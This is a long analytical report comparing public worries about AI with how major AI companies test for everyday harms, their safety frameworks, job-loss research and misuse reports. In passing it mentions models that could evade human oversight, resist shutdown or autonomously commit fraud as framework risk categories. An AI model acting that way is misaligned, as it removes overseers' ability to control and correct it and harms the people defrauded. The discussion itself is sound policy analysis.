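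Deskilling doesn't have a heading either, although cognitive dependency came second only to job loss in Anthropic's own poll.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a similar order of priorities. The first five of its seven opening points about safety concern cyberattacks, resistance to jailbreaks, alignment, monitoring for misaligned behaviour, and a decline in how well people can monitor the model's reasoning. Everyday harms appear in the last two points. The sixth includes requests to help with fraud, and the seventh covers users under 18 and conversations where the danger becomes clear only from context. OpenAI tests for fraud in agents, which could carry out a scam as well as write the messages.

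### How Anthropic tests conversations about suicide

Anthropic's tests on suicide and self-harm show what companies can learn about an everyday harm before releasing a model. In the simpler tests, the model receives a single message. Some messages suggest that the user may be at risk, and Anthropic counts how often the reply is harmless. Others are harmless questions on the same subject, and Anthropic counts how often the model wrongly refuses to answer. The second measure matters because a model that refused to discuss suicide at all would score very well on the first.

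Anthropic ran the tests in two settings. One used the model as other businesses can get it, without a system prompt (standing instructions that a company adds before a conversation begins). The other used Anthropic's consumer website, claude.ai, with a nearly final version of its system prompt. Claude Fable 5.1 replied harmlessly to 99.3% of the risky messages without the prompt and to all of them with it. It refused none of the harmless questions without the prompt and 0.45% of them with it.

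Longer conversations are much harder. To test them, Anthropic's experts describe an imaginary user, including the person's aims and tactics, and an older Claude model writes that user's messages. Each conversation is graded against criteria for suicide and self-harm, and the score is the share of conversations in which the tested model responded appropriately throughout.

| Model | Without a system prompt | On claude.ai | Difference in points |
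|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 58% | 100% | 42 |
| Fable 5.1 | 60% | 94% | 34 |
| Sonnet 5 | 63% | 90% | 27 |
| Opus 5 | 69% | 90% | 21 |

One poor reply can spoil the result for a long conversation, and the score doesn't measure how serious the mistake was, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that 40% of the replies were dangerous. Anthropic's reviewers found that the model sometimes implied that self-harm works as a way of coping, or agreed with a user's fears about seeking help. They report that the same replies also discouraged self-harm and pointed to human support. They also found that the model improved on the previous one, for example by asking more directly whether the user was having suicidal thoughts.

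The system prompt makes a large difference for every model in the table. Before launch, Anthropic added language to it to address weaknesses its reviewers had found. That helps people who use claude.ai, but businesses that build their own chatbots on the model have to write their own instructions. Anthropic encourages them to add comparable safeguards, but the test doesn't measure how many do. A vulnerable person also may not know which company's model an app uses.

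The differences between models are much less reliable. Anthropic gives Fable 5.1 a margin of error of 14 points without a system prompt and 7 points on claude.ai. If these are 95% confidence intervals, they imply only about 50 conversations in each setting. Fable 5.1's two-point lead over Fable 5 without the prompt and its six-point deficit on claude.ai are both within the margin of error.

The test's design has other limitations. A language model following a script may not write like someone in crisis, and it can't stop replying because it feels worse, as a person might. Anthropic also ran the tests without some of the safeguards used in its products, so real conversations may go better than the scores suggest. Above all, the test measures only what the tested model writes, so researchers would have to follow real users to learn whether they became safer.

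### How OpenAI tests emotional reliance

In October 2025, an addendum to the GPT-5 system card added a test for emotional reliance, which OpenAI defines as unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. A language model grades each reply, and the score is the share of replies that don't break the company's policy on the subject. The addendum also introduced a test of replies to users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania.

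OpenAI deliberately made both tests hard by building them around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it makes models harder to compare. An old model will do badly on a test made from its own failures, so a new model can beat the old model's score without being much better in general.

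OpenAI also reported results on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. An automated measure found that the updated GPT-5 complied with the company's desired behaviour in 92% of them, compared with 27% for the previous version. Human experts found a smaller improvement over the older GPT-4o, with 39% fewer undesired responses. The two results don't contradict each other, because they involve different older models, but they give reason to doubt that clinicians would approve of 92% of the replies.

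By September 2026, emotional reliance was one of six categories in OpenAI's tests for users under 18, along with self-harm, sexual content, eating disorders, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra not to engage in romantic roleplay with teenagers or present itself to them as a substitute for real relationships. It says the model should not encourage exclusive relationships or dependence in users of any age. Astra scored higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six categories, although the largest gains were in eating disorders and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities.

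Anthropic's closest published work is on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell people what they want to hear. Its post on user wellbeing covers two subjects: sycophancy, and suicide and self-harm. Sycophancy may well contribute to emotional reliance. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe a survey of almost 600 users of AI friendship apps in which people who found the app more agreeable also reported more signs of addiction. But the survey relied on self-reports and can't show that agreeable chatbots cause addiction.

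Even a perfect score on OpenAI's test would not answer the public's main question about chatbots and relationships. A chatbot could take up the evenings that someone used to spend with friends without giving a single reply that a grader would mark as unsafe under the policy. That kind of dependence develops over weeks or months, across many conversations.

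## Which harms the safety frameworks cover

OpenAI tests its models for emotional reliance, but a bad result doesn't trigger anything in the company's safety framework. The framework has triggers only for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have similarly short lists. None of the four companies sets a threshold for job loss, lost privacy or wrong answers. The frameworks partly cover fraud and political manipulation.

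### How a threshold works

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model would pose a serious risk of severe harm, and the company commits to certain safeguards for any model that crosses it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good example because a model has since crossed one of its highest thresholds.

OpenAI set two levels of cyberattack capability. A model reaches "High" if, for instance, it can carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target by itself. It reaches "Critical" if it can find unknown flaws in many important, well-protected systems and turn those flaws into working attacks without human help.

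Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and compares the results with scores it chose in advance. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the results, can ask for a closer study by human experts, and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it.

At the High level, OpenAI must protect the model from theft and have safeguards against misuse before outsiders get access. At the Critical level, it needs safeguards even while developing the model. In 2025 it hadn't worked out what those safeguards should be, so it promised to halt development of any such model until it had.

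OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) announced that Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that new monitoring added about 20% to the model's computing needs. Reaching a threshold can therefore raise a company's computing costs.

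The commitments are still fairly loose. Coggins and colleagues point out that OpenAI's chief executive can reject the advisory group's advice or decide without it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. Several companies have since revised their frameworks, so their scores don't describe the current versions.

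### OpenAI's framework and the MIT risk taxonomy

Coggins and colleagues found that OpenAI's framework calls for tests in three of the MIT risk taxonomy's 24 subdomains: cyberattacks and weapons (4.2), governance failure (6.5) and dangerous capabilities (7.2). It calls for research, but not regular tests, in three more: competitive dynamics (6.4), AI pursuing its own goals (7.1) and lack of capability or robustness (7.3). Coggins and colleagues emphasise the 21 subdomains without tests, 18 of which also have no research.

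Lost privacy, false information, impersonation, weaker human ties and job losses are all among the 18 subdomains that Coggins and colleagues mark "allows evaluation", meaning that under the framework OpenAI may test for them but doesn't have to.

The figure of 21 is better evidence that OpenAI's framework is narrow than that OpenAI does little about the other harms. OpenAI wrote the document for extreme risks, so it was never likely to cover most of a list that includes toxic language and environmental harm. The three subdomains also don't match OpenAI's three tracked risk areas one to one, since weapons and cyberattacks share subdomain 4.2. Coverage within a subdomain is partial too, and the framework calls for no tests on powerful explosives or autonomous weapons.

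### OpenAI's criteria applied to three everyday harms

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. Its framework doesn't apply the criteria to job loss, fraud or emotional reliance, so the judgments in this table are estimates based on OpenAI's definitions.

| Criterion | Meaning | Job loss | Fraud | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | There is a causal path from the AI capability to severe harm | Yes | Yes | Uncertain |
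| Measurable | Tests can closely track the potential for the harm | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful |
| Severe | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Possible | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Net new | Nobody could cause it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can remedy it | No | Mostly | No |

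Job loss could be severe enough to meet OpenAI's threshold. If five million people each lost $50,000 a year in pay, the total would be $250 billion a year, although OpenAI might not count lost wages as damage when employers save the same amount. Job loss fails the last criterion because layoffs would probably spread over years and governments could respond with benefits or retraining. It is also hard to measure before a release.

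The companies set thresholds for AI that can replace workers, but only for workers who do AI research. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses one threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a similar threshold for Google's own teams that work on AI capabilities. Both companies are concerned that AI would then improve too fast for people to manage the risks, not that researchers would lose their jobs.

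Fraud comes much closer to meeting the criteria. Victims lose their money immediately and often can't get it back. The main obstacle is severity, since OpenAI would have to add up a huge number of scams to reach hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. Scammers also had plenty of tools in 2021, though no cheap way to hold thousands of convincing conversations at once.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has nearly the same criteria, and OpenAI acknowledges that an earlier version influenced its own criteria. But unlike OpenAI, Meta includes fraud. One of the catastrophic outcomes it lists is large-scale casualties or "significant financial loss to individuals or organizations" through mass fraud, extortion and scams. Its examples include impersonation and "pig butchering", in which a scammer wins a victim's trust over a long period before taking their money. Meta doesn't say how large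 a loss must be to count as significant, so it may include fraud because its threshold for severity is lower than OpenAI's.

Of the three, emotional reliance has the weakest case for inclusion. OpenAI would have to link it to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, which is conceivable for suicide but not for loneliness. Dependence also builds slowly, and a company that notices the problem can change the model.

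The criteria exclude more than everyday harms. OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear weapons in 2025, partly because nobody can study the risk fully without classified information, and made them a research topic instead. The criteria also leave room for judgement. OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement even though it calls the harmful consequences "hard-to-predict", which is a generous reading of a rule that requires a plausible route to a specific level of harm.

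Meta acknowledges that its framework can exclude catastrophic harms, such as those that unfold gradually or that people can partly remedy. This rule probably excludes more of the public's worries than any other. A slow harm can do as much damage as a sudden one. The best argument for the rule is that a company can respond to a slow harm after release but may get no second chance with a biological weapon.

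### The four companies' frameworks in 2026

OpenAI now has two frameworks. In May 2026 it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. According to OpenAI (2026), the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

| Framework | Risks covered | Main change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Separated the company's own plans from its advice to the industry |
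| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment | Added lower thresholds for two risks |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Rewrite under way in August |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | New document |
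| Meta, version 2 | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks, including mass fraud; loss of control | Added loss of control |

All four companies' frameworks cover biological and chemical weapons, as well as some version of AI that escapes human control or automates AI research. Three have thresholds for cyberattacks. Anthropic's has none, but Anthropic covers cyberattacks in its system cards, and a proposal for regulation on its website lists them among four priority risks. A missing threshold is therefore poor evidence that a company ignores a harm, including an everyday one.

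Anthropic has made its commitments less firm. In its earlier policy, it promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Since February, it has listed the safeguards it thinks the whole industry needs but says it can't promise to adopt them if other companies don't. It argues that if careful companies paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. In place of the old promise, it now publishes safety goals and a regular report on the risks of its models.

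Google DeepMind's change could have made room for less extreme harms. The post *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, updated April 2026) describes the new thresholds as a way to spot "potential less extreme risks sooner". So far the company has added one such threshold for CBRN weapons and one for models that could evade human oversight. The wording is also vague. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a post by a team member at the research organisation GovAI, points out that the company never explains how "significant" harm from CBRN weapons differs from "severe" harm.

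METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that publish frameworks, including Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks they hadn't already identified. These companies therefore have no clear way to add a harm that isn't already on their lists. Meta is more open than most, since it says that user feedback and serious incidents can lead it to add a risk that meets its criteria.

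### Persuasion and manipulation

Of the risks that have moved in and out of the frameworks, persuasion is the closest to everyday life. OpenAI tracked it in the first version of its framework. According to Coggins and colleagues, the company rated its o1 model "Medium" for persuasion and then released it. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025.

OpenAI's reasons were that persuasion didn't fit its criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It promised to deal with the risk by other means, such as banning the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying, investigating propaganda operations, and supporting technical standards and state laws on labelling where content comes from.

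Google DeepMind, by contrast, added "harmful manipulation" to its safety framework in September 2025. Flynn and colleagues define this as the misuse of a model to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes situations, leading to severe harm. They say the category came out of the company's research into how AI manipulates people. A company representative quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) said it had developed new tests for harmful manipulation, some with human participants.

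Google DeepMind still calls its manipulation category exploratory. It argues against very costly security for models that could manipulate people, because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself. Under OpenAI's last criterion, both of these would be reasons against tracking the risk at all. The companies may therefore agree about how manipulation causes harm and disagree mainly about which risks belong in a framework.

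OpenAI resumed covering manipulation in May 2026, but only in the framework it wrote for regulators. That framework has three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI says its approach to manipulation is at an early stage and that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. That is reasonable for propaganda campaigns, which depend on how people use a model and where they spread its output. The approach also means that no test result on manipulation would lead OpenAI to hold back a model under either framework.

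Anthropic has no threshold for persuasion, and manipulation isn't one of Meta's three risk areas.

Now that manipulation is covered again, the frameworks match the polls a little more closely, since political propaganda and manipulation were both among the top five worries in YouGov's April survey. But OpenAI's definition centres on propaganda, election interference and similar campaigns, so it probably would not cover a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice or keeps a lonely person talking all night.

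### How the law defines the risks

Frameworks began as voluntary documents, but some now have legal force. Stelling and colleagues explain that a developer can show it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires a framework that meets set standards. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework. The state can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it isn't clear what counts as a violation.

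OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy both sets of rules, so it is a useful guide to what they cover. OpenAI's definition of a systemic risk includes any foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. This threshold is far lower than the Preparedness Framework's.

The lower threshold covers few additional everyday harms because the damage must come from a "single incident". Scammers could steal several billion dollars in a year without any one scam coming near $1 billion. Job losses spread across thousands of employers wouldn't qualify either.

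The definition of loss of control includes a model acting autonomously in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. An AI agent that stole money through fraud on its own initiative could therefore fall under loss of control, while a criminal who used the same agent to steal the same amount would not, even though the harm to the victims would be equally bad.

Anthropic keeps these legal definitions out of its main policy and deals with legal thresholds in other documents. The main policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with examples such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Google DeepMind has no separate compliance framework. The GovAI team member welcomes this and doubts that Anthropic and OpenAI needed one.

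The companies have also influenced the law. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, their frameworks served as a foundation for California's law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Governments therefore started from documents in which the companies had already chosen the risks, so the legal requirements are weak evidence that the companies chose the right ones.

### Usage policies and product safety teams

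All four companies say they deal with other harms elsewhere. Anthropic refers to its usage policy, which sets rules for customers, and its research on societal impacts. Google DeepMind mentions Google's AI principles and wider safety practices, and Meta mentions its "other safety and integrity processes". OpenAI says its safety work covers many harms less severe than those in its framework.

The safety frameworks don't list everything the companies care about. As evidence, OpenAI links to a study of how people use ChatGPT emotionally, a paper on fairness in chatbots and a report on misuse of its products. Meta reviews the risks of every new launch and says that matters outside its framework can affect whether it finally releases a model.

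The other channels, however, are harder for outsiders to check. The frameworks describe in advance what would make a company add safeguards or hold back a model. For harms handled through the other channels, none of the four companies gives a comparable trigger in its framework, such as a rate of successful scams at which it would delay a release. California's fines for breaking a framework also give companies some reason to make only a few narrow promises in them.

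Usage policies work for fraud because a scammer is misusing the product and the company can close the account. They work less well for dependence on chatbots. A dependent user may not be breaking any rule, so the company has to change how the model behaves. Usage policies also fit job loss poorly, because an employer who replaces a call centre with chatbots is using the product as intended. Of the alternatives the companies name, research on societal impacts fits job loss best, but it can only provide measurements or warnings.

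## Company studies of jobs, emotional reliance and misuse in real use

Anthropic and OpenAI both employ economists who study how AI affects jobs, and both investigate criminals who use their chatbots. Most of this work is missing from the counts of safety papers, partly because the companies publish it as economic research or security reports and partly because much of it is newer than the counts. This work is the strongest evidence against the idea that AI companies ignore the public's worries.

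### How Anthropic sorts conversations into job tasks

Since February 2025, Anthropic's Economic Index has tracked what people use its chatbot Claude for. To keep employees from reading private conversations, Anthropic uses a system called Clio, which it described in a 2024 paper. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Clio then groups similar summaries, drops any group that comes from too few people, and gives the rest a label such as "help with tax forms". Researchers see the labels and the totals.

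For the index, Claude also answers a fixed set of questions about each anonymised transcript. In the January 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026), these included how complex the task was, whether Claude succeeded, and whether the user wanted help with work, study or personal matters. Claude also matches the conversation to a task in O*NET, a US government database of what people do in each occupation. For example, a request to fix a broken web page might match a task that web developers perform and count towards the total for that occupation.

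Anthropic's March edition (2026) covered one week in February. For the June edition (2026), Anthropic sampled conversations every day. Personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, when people asked for more emotional support and medical advice.

A match with an occupation doesn't mean that someone in that occupation sent the message. For example, a patient who asks about side effects may add to the total for pharmacists. In a survey linked to the June data, 23% of respondents were managers, but only 4% of sessions involved management tasks, probably because managers use Claude for other tasks.

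Even a perfect match would not measure job loss. If an accountant hands Claude a third of her tasks, her employer may dismiss a colleague, take on more clients or shorten everyone's hours, and her conversations with Claude would look the same in each case. The index classifies a conversation as "automated" when the user gives Claude a task with little further input, so a request to translate one letter counts. Anthropic's data also can't show when an employer replaces workers with another company's software.

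### What the companies report about jobs

In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) developed a measure called observed exposure, which combines the tasks a language model could do in theory with the tasks people already use Claude for, and gives more weight to automated use. According to TechInformed, they found no systematic rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations since ChatGPT came out, but they did find tentative evidence that employers had slowed hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds into those occupations.

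Three days after publishing the paper, Anthropic corrected a chart of how often people started new jobs. The first version had swapped the labels for the most exposed and the unexposed occupations, so anyone who relied on it could have drawn the opposite conclusion about hiring.

OpenAI's AI Jobs Transition Framework, published in April 2026, also goes beyond theoretical exposure. For each occupation, it also covers whether the work needs a human and whether customers would buy more of it if it became cheaper. If companies order much more software once it costs less, for example, programmers may keep their jobs even though AI writes most of the code.

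Kollmeyer reported for Morningstar that OpenAI's economists put 18% of US jobs at relatively higher risk in the near term. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) quotes the paper's warning that its categories "are not job loss forecasts". AI could in theory handle 90% of the tasks in the highest-risk occupations, but workers use it for far fewer. Unemployment had also risen less in these occupations than in those where OpenAI expects the least immediate change. This is reassuring about the present, but it also means nobody has yet shown that the categories predict job losses.

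Route Fifty's *OpenAI researchers see current chatbot use supporting — not replacing — workers* (2025) reported that OpenAI researchers had argued earlier that chatbots support workers rather than replace them. But people who use ChatGPT at work still have jobs, so their messages are poor evidence of whether chatbots replace workers.

Anthropic's economists later interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude for a report published in November, *Working with AI* (2026). The interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring. These companies are Anthropic's customers and may not be typical. Still, the answers fit the tentative finding about young workers and suggest that researchers looking for AI's effects on jobs should check hiring before layoffs.

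Anthropic's own workforce has changed in a similar way. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior positions made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring. By August, AI agents that staff worked with interactively ran for six hours for every hour an employee worked. A fast-growing AI company is an unusual employer, so these findings are better evidence of what is possible than of what most firms will do.

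In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic employees and US workers how much of their present job AI could do by 2030. More than half of the Anthropic employees said 80% or more, compared with 5% of the US workers. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also predicted higher unemployment.

Anthropic has no single position on AI's effect on jobs. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Its head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued in July 2026 that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment (Fortune, 2026). Both could be right, since McCrory was describing the past and Amodei was making a forecast. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, which models the US in 2030, is consistent with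 both. In that model, unemployment stays within its historical range unless economic growth becomes faster than any on record, in which case knowledge workers do badly.

#### The survey of Claude users

The June index includes a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, whose answers Anthropic linked to up to 20 of their sessions. One in ten thought they were likely to lose their job within a year, slightly below the normal yearly rate of job loss in the US. Of those, 38% gave AI as a reason, or about 4% of the whole sample. Respondents were more worried about others, and over a third gave a junior colleague more than a 60% chance of losing their job.

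People who handed whole tasks to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. They may have seen the benefits, or optimists may delegate more. The pattern held when Anthropic accounted for how long people had used Claude, but Anthropic couldn't rule out that optimists delegate more.

The survey also covered learning, which bears on the public's fear of deskilling. It found that 68% of respondents said they learned more with AI, and heavy delegators were about as likely to say so as everyone else. Anthropic warns that people can lose skills without noticing, so a test of what they can still do without AI would be much better evidence.

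The respondents were far from typical of workers. Only 12% were women, and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers.

### Emotional reliance

The most informative company-backed research on chatbots and loneliness is a pair of linked papers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published in March 2025. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, by Phang, Lampe and colleagues, used software to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues and surveyed over 4,000 users. It found that emotional conversations were rare and that a small group of users accounted for a large share of them.

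The other paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* by Fang, Liu and colleagues, describes a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. Participants answered questions about loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

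In every group, people who used ChatGPT more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Voice users seemed at first to be less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, but this advantage shrank among the heaviest users. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than conversations on topics people chose freely.

The trial is weakest on the question that matters most to the public, which is whether using a chatbot makes people lonelier. It had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show the average effect of using one. The trial randomly assigned how people talked to ChatGPT and what about, but participants chose how long to spend on it, and lonely people may spend longer. It also lasted only four weeks, which is short for a habit that may take months to form.

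Anthropic published a study of emotional conversations in June 2025. Using Clio, it found that 2.9% of about 4.5 million Claude conversations involved emotional support, personal advice or companionship, and that companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%. Users tended to sound slightly more positive at the end of these conversations than at the start. This is weak evidence of a benefit because the study covered individual conversations and didn't follow people over time. A person can cheer up during every conversation and still become dependent over a year.

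In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so this amounts to about 1.2 million people.

### What Claude users hope for and fear

Emotional use looks much more common when you count people instead of conversations. In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview with a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 16% of them talked about emotional support as a benefit and 12% about emotional dependence as a harm. Someone who confides in Claude once a month would hardly affect the 2.9% of conversations but could easily be among the 16% of people interviewed.

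People who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. One graduate student told Claude things they couldn't tell their partner, and compared this to an emotional affair.

Anthropic used Claude to classify the answers. It also separated harms people had experienced or observed from those they only expected, which most polls don't do.

| Harm | Mentioned it | Had seen it first-hand | Only expected it |
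|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable answers | 37% | 29% | 8% |
| Economic displacement | 18% | 4% | 14% |
| Time savings that prove illusory | 18% | 17% | 1% |
| Loss of thinking skills | 17% | 8% | 9% |
| Emotional dependence | 12% | 5% | 7% |

Unreliability is by far the harm respondents had experienced most often, while job displacement is mostly a fear about the future. Loss of thinking skills falls between the two, and educators were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as the average respondent to have witnessed it, presumably in their students.

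Interviewees also answered a separate question about how AI could develop in ways that went against what people wanted or valued. The leading worries were unreliability (27%), jobs and the economy (22%) and loss of human autonomy (22%), followed by loss of thinking skills (16%). False information and jobs also lead many of the American polls. Privacy came only seventh (13%), and it dropped similarly in YouGov's open-ended interviews. Existential risk came up in 7% of interviews, while 12% of people complained that AI was too restricted, so a company that simply followed its users' wishes might end up with weaker safeguards.

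Worry about jobs predicted people's overall view of AI better than any other worry. Anthropic also found that respondents in the quarter with the occupations most exposed to Claude worried about displacement three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter. The exposure measure therefore tracks fear of job loss, but this finding doesn't show whether it tracks actual job losses.

Interviews with Claude users probably understate public worry. Anthropic's interviewer asked them about their hopes before their fears, which may have put them in a positive mood. People who use AI also worried less in the Anthropic Public Record, a survey of the general population: 54% of those who used AI at work every day worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who didn't use AI at all.

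### Fraud and influence operations

OpenAI has published reports on the misuse of its models since early 2024, including at least five between February and October 2026. Its investigators look for linked accounts, examine what the users asked for, search for the users' activity elsewhere online, and ban the accounts. The reports describe selected cases.

The reports cover one of the public's main worries, but they devote more space to influence operations than to fraud. The contents page of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) lists four covert influence operations and two named scams. Three of the four later reports cover only influence operations.

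The exception is a case from Poipet, a Cambodian border town. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* describes a network that ran romance, fake-investment and fake-police scams. WhatsApp supplied the tip, according to *ChatGPT成诈骗工具，OpenAI重拳出击* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet IT之家. The scammers used ChatGPT to invent identities, translate messages to victims and draft office notices. Some of their material concerned human trafficking and forced crime. OpenAI banned the accounts and passed information to other companies. It didn't know the victims' total losses, though scammers had mentioned individual losses of thousands of dollars.

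Anthropic's August 2025 misuse report includes the case of a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that offered Claude's help in writing emotionally convincing messages for romance scams.

The latest influence report is OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026. Antoniuk (2026) explains in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that Russian operatives ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. The centre's local employees, who apparently didn't know whom they worked for, produced much of the research it published.

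Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) adds that the operatives mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5 on its impact scale, the first it had disrupted at that level. AI seems to have made the operation easier to run, but its reach seems to have come from elsewhere. By contrast, the campaign described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) appears to have reached relatively small audiences.

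OpenAI's reports on misuse describe the methods of the networks it has disrupted and count them. By October 2025, the count had passed 40 since the reporting began. That total is a poor measure of how common AI-aided fraud is, because it leaves out scammers OpenAI didn't catch, those who worked alone, and victims and their losses. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that some offenders use several companies' models, so a banned scammer may continue with another company's model. Many people fear impersonation by voice cloning, but a criminal who clones a voice with another company's software might never appear in OpenAI's records.

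OpenAI also chooses which cases to publish, and it sometimes has a stake in them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, describes accounts, probably from China, that claimed that data centres were raising electricity prices. OpenAI needs data centres and benefits if readers associate this complaint with foreign propaganda. The accounts may well be what OpenAI says they are, but many Americans hold the same view independently.

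### Outside checks and effects on products

AI companies publish far more research on jobs than on emotional reliance. Anthropic's *Economics* page lists studies of robots, scientists' use of Claude and AI agents that trade with each other, and the team says it also funds outside research. OpenAI's economists run a data hub called Signals. Job loss is one of the best-covered public worries in these publications, but it has no heading in Anthropic's system card and no threshold in any of the four companies' frameworks.

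Outsiders can check some of this research. Anthropic has a public tool for exploring the index's data by state and occupation, and OpenAI lets people download data and a description of its methods, though it shows results for smaller regions only where privacy thresholds allow. An economist can recalculate the published totals but can't check whether the software put the right conversations into each category, because that would mean reading them. Each company also decides what to release. That matters because only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about AI, the lowest share for any institution in the Anthropic Public Record.

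One way around the problem is to work with outside researchers. In the 2025 trial, MIT researchers collected their own questionnaire answers, so they didn't have to rely on OpenAI's account of its users. The blog post *How Will AI Change Our Jobs?* (2026) describes an OpenAI programme that gives outside economists access to its tools, though access to usage data would be more useful for this purpose.

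The misuse investigations have the most direct effect, because the company bans the accounts it finds. Research on emotional reliance probably influenced products too, but that is harder to prove. OpenAI added break reminders for long sessions in August 2025 and tests for emotional reliance that October, both within months of the MIT trial. But by then it had also acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes missed signs of delusion or emotional dependency, which would have been enough reason to make these changes without the research.

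The research on jobs has had no comparable effect. Anthropic's June report describes several changes to how the company measures the use of Claude, but none to Claude itself. The company's economists write mainly for governments, and it has published proposals for limiting displacement and supporting workers who lose their jobs. Leaving action on jobs largely to governments is reasonable, since Anthropic can stop Claude from writing scams but has no control over whether employers hire graduates.

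## Public, expert and company priorities compared harm by harm

The companies' economists study jobs and their safety teams study dangerous capabilities, but neither group tries to work out which harm is worse. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to make that judgement for all 24 risks in the MIT risk taxonomy. With their answers, we can compare what the public fears, what experts fear and what the companies work on, although much of the data is missing.

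### How the experts rated 24 risks

In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025 and published the results in June 2026. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) according to how likely they thought each was over the next five years. An expert who put 15 points on "catastrophic" was estimating a 15% chance of catastrophe.

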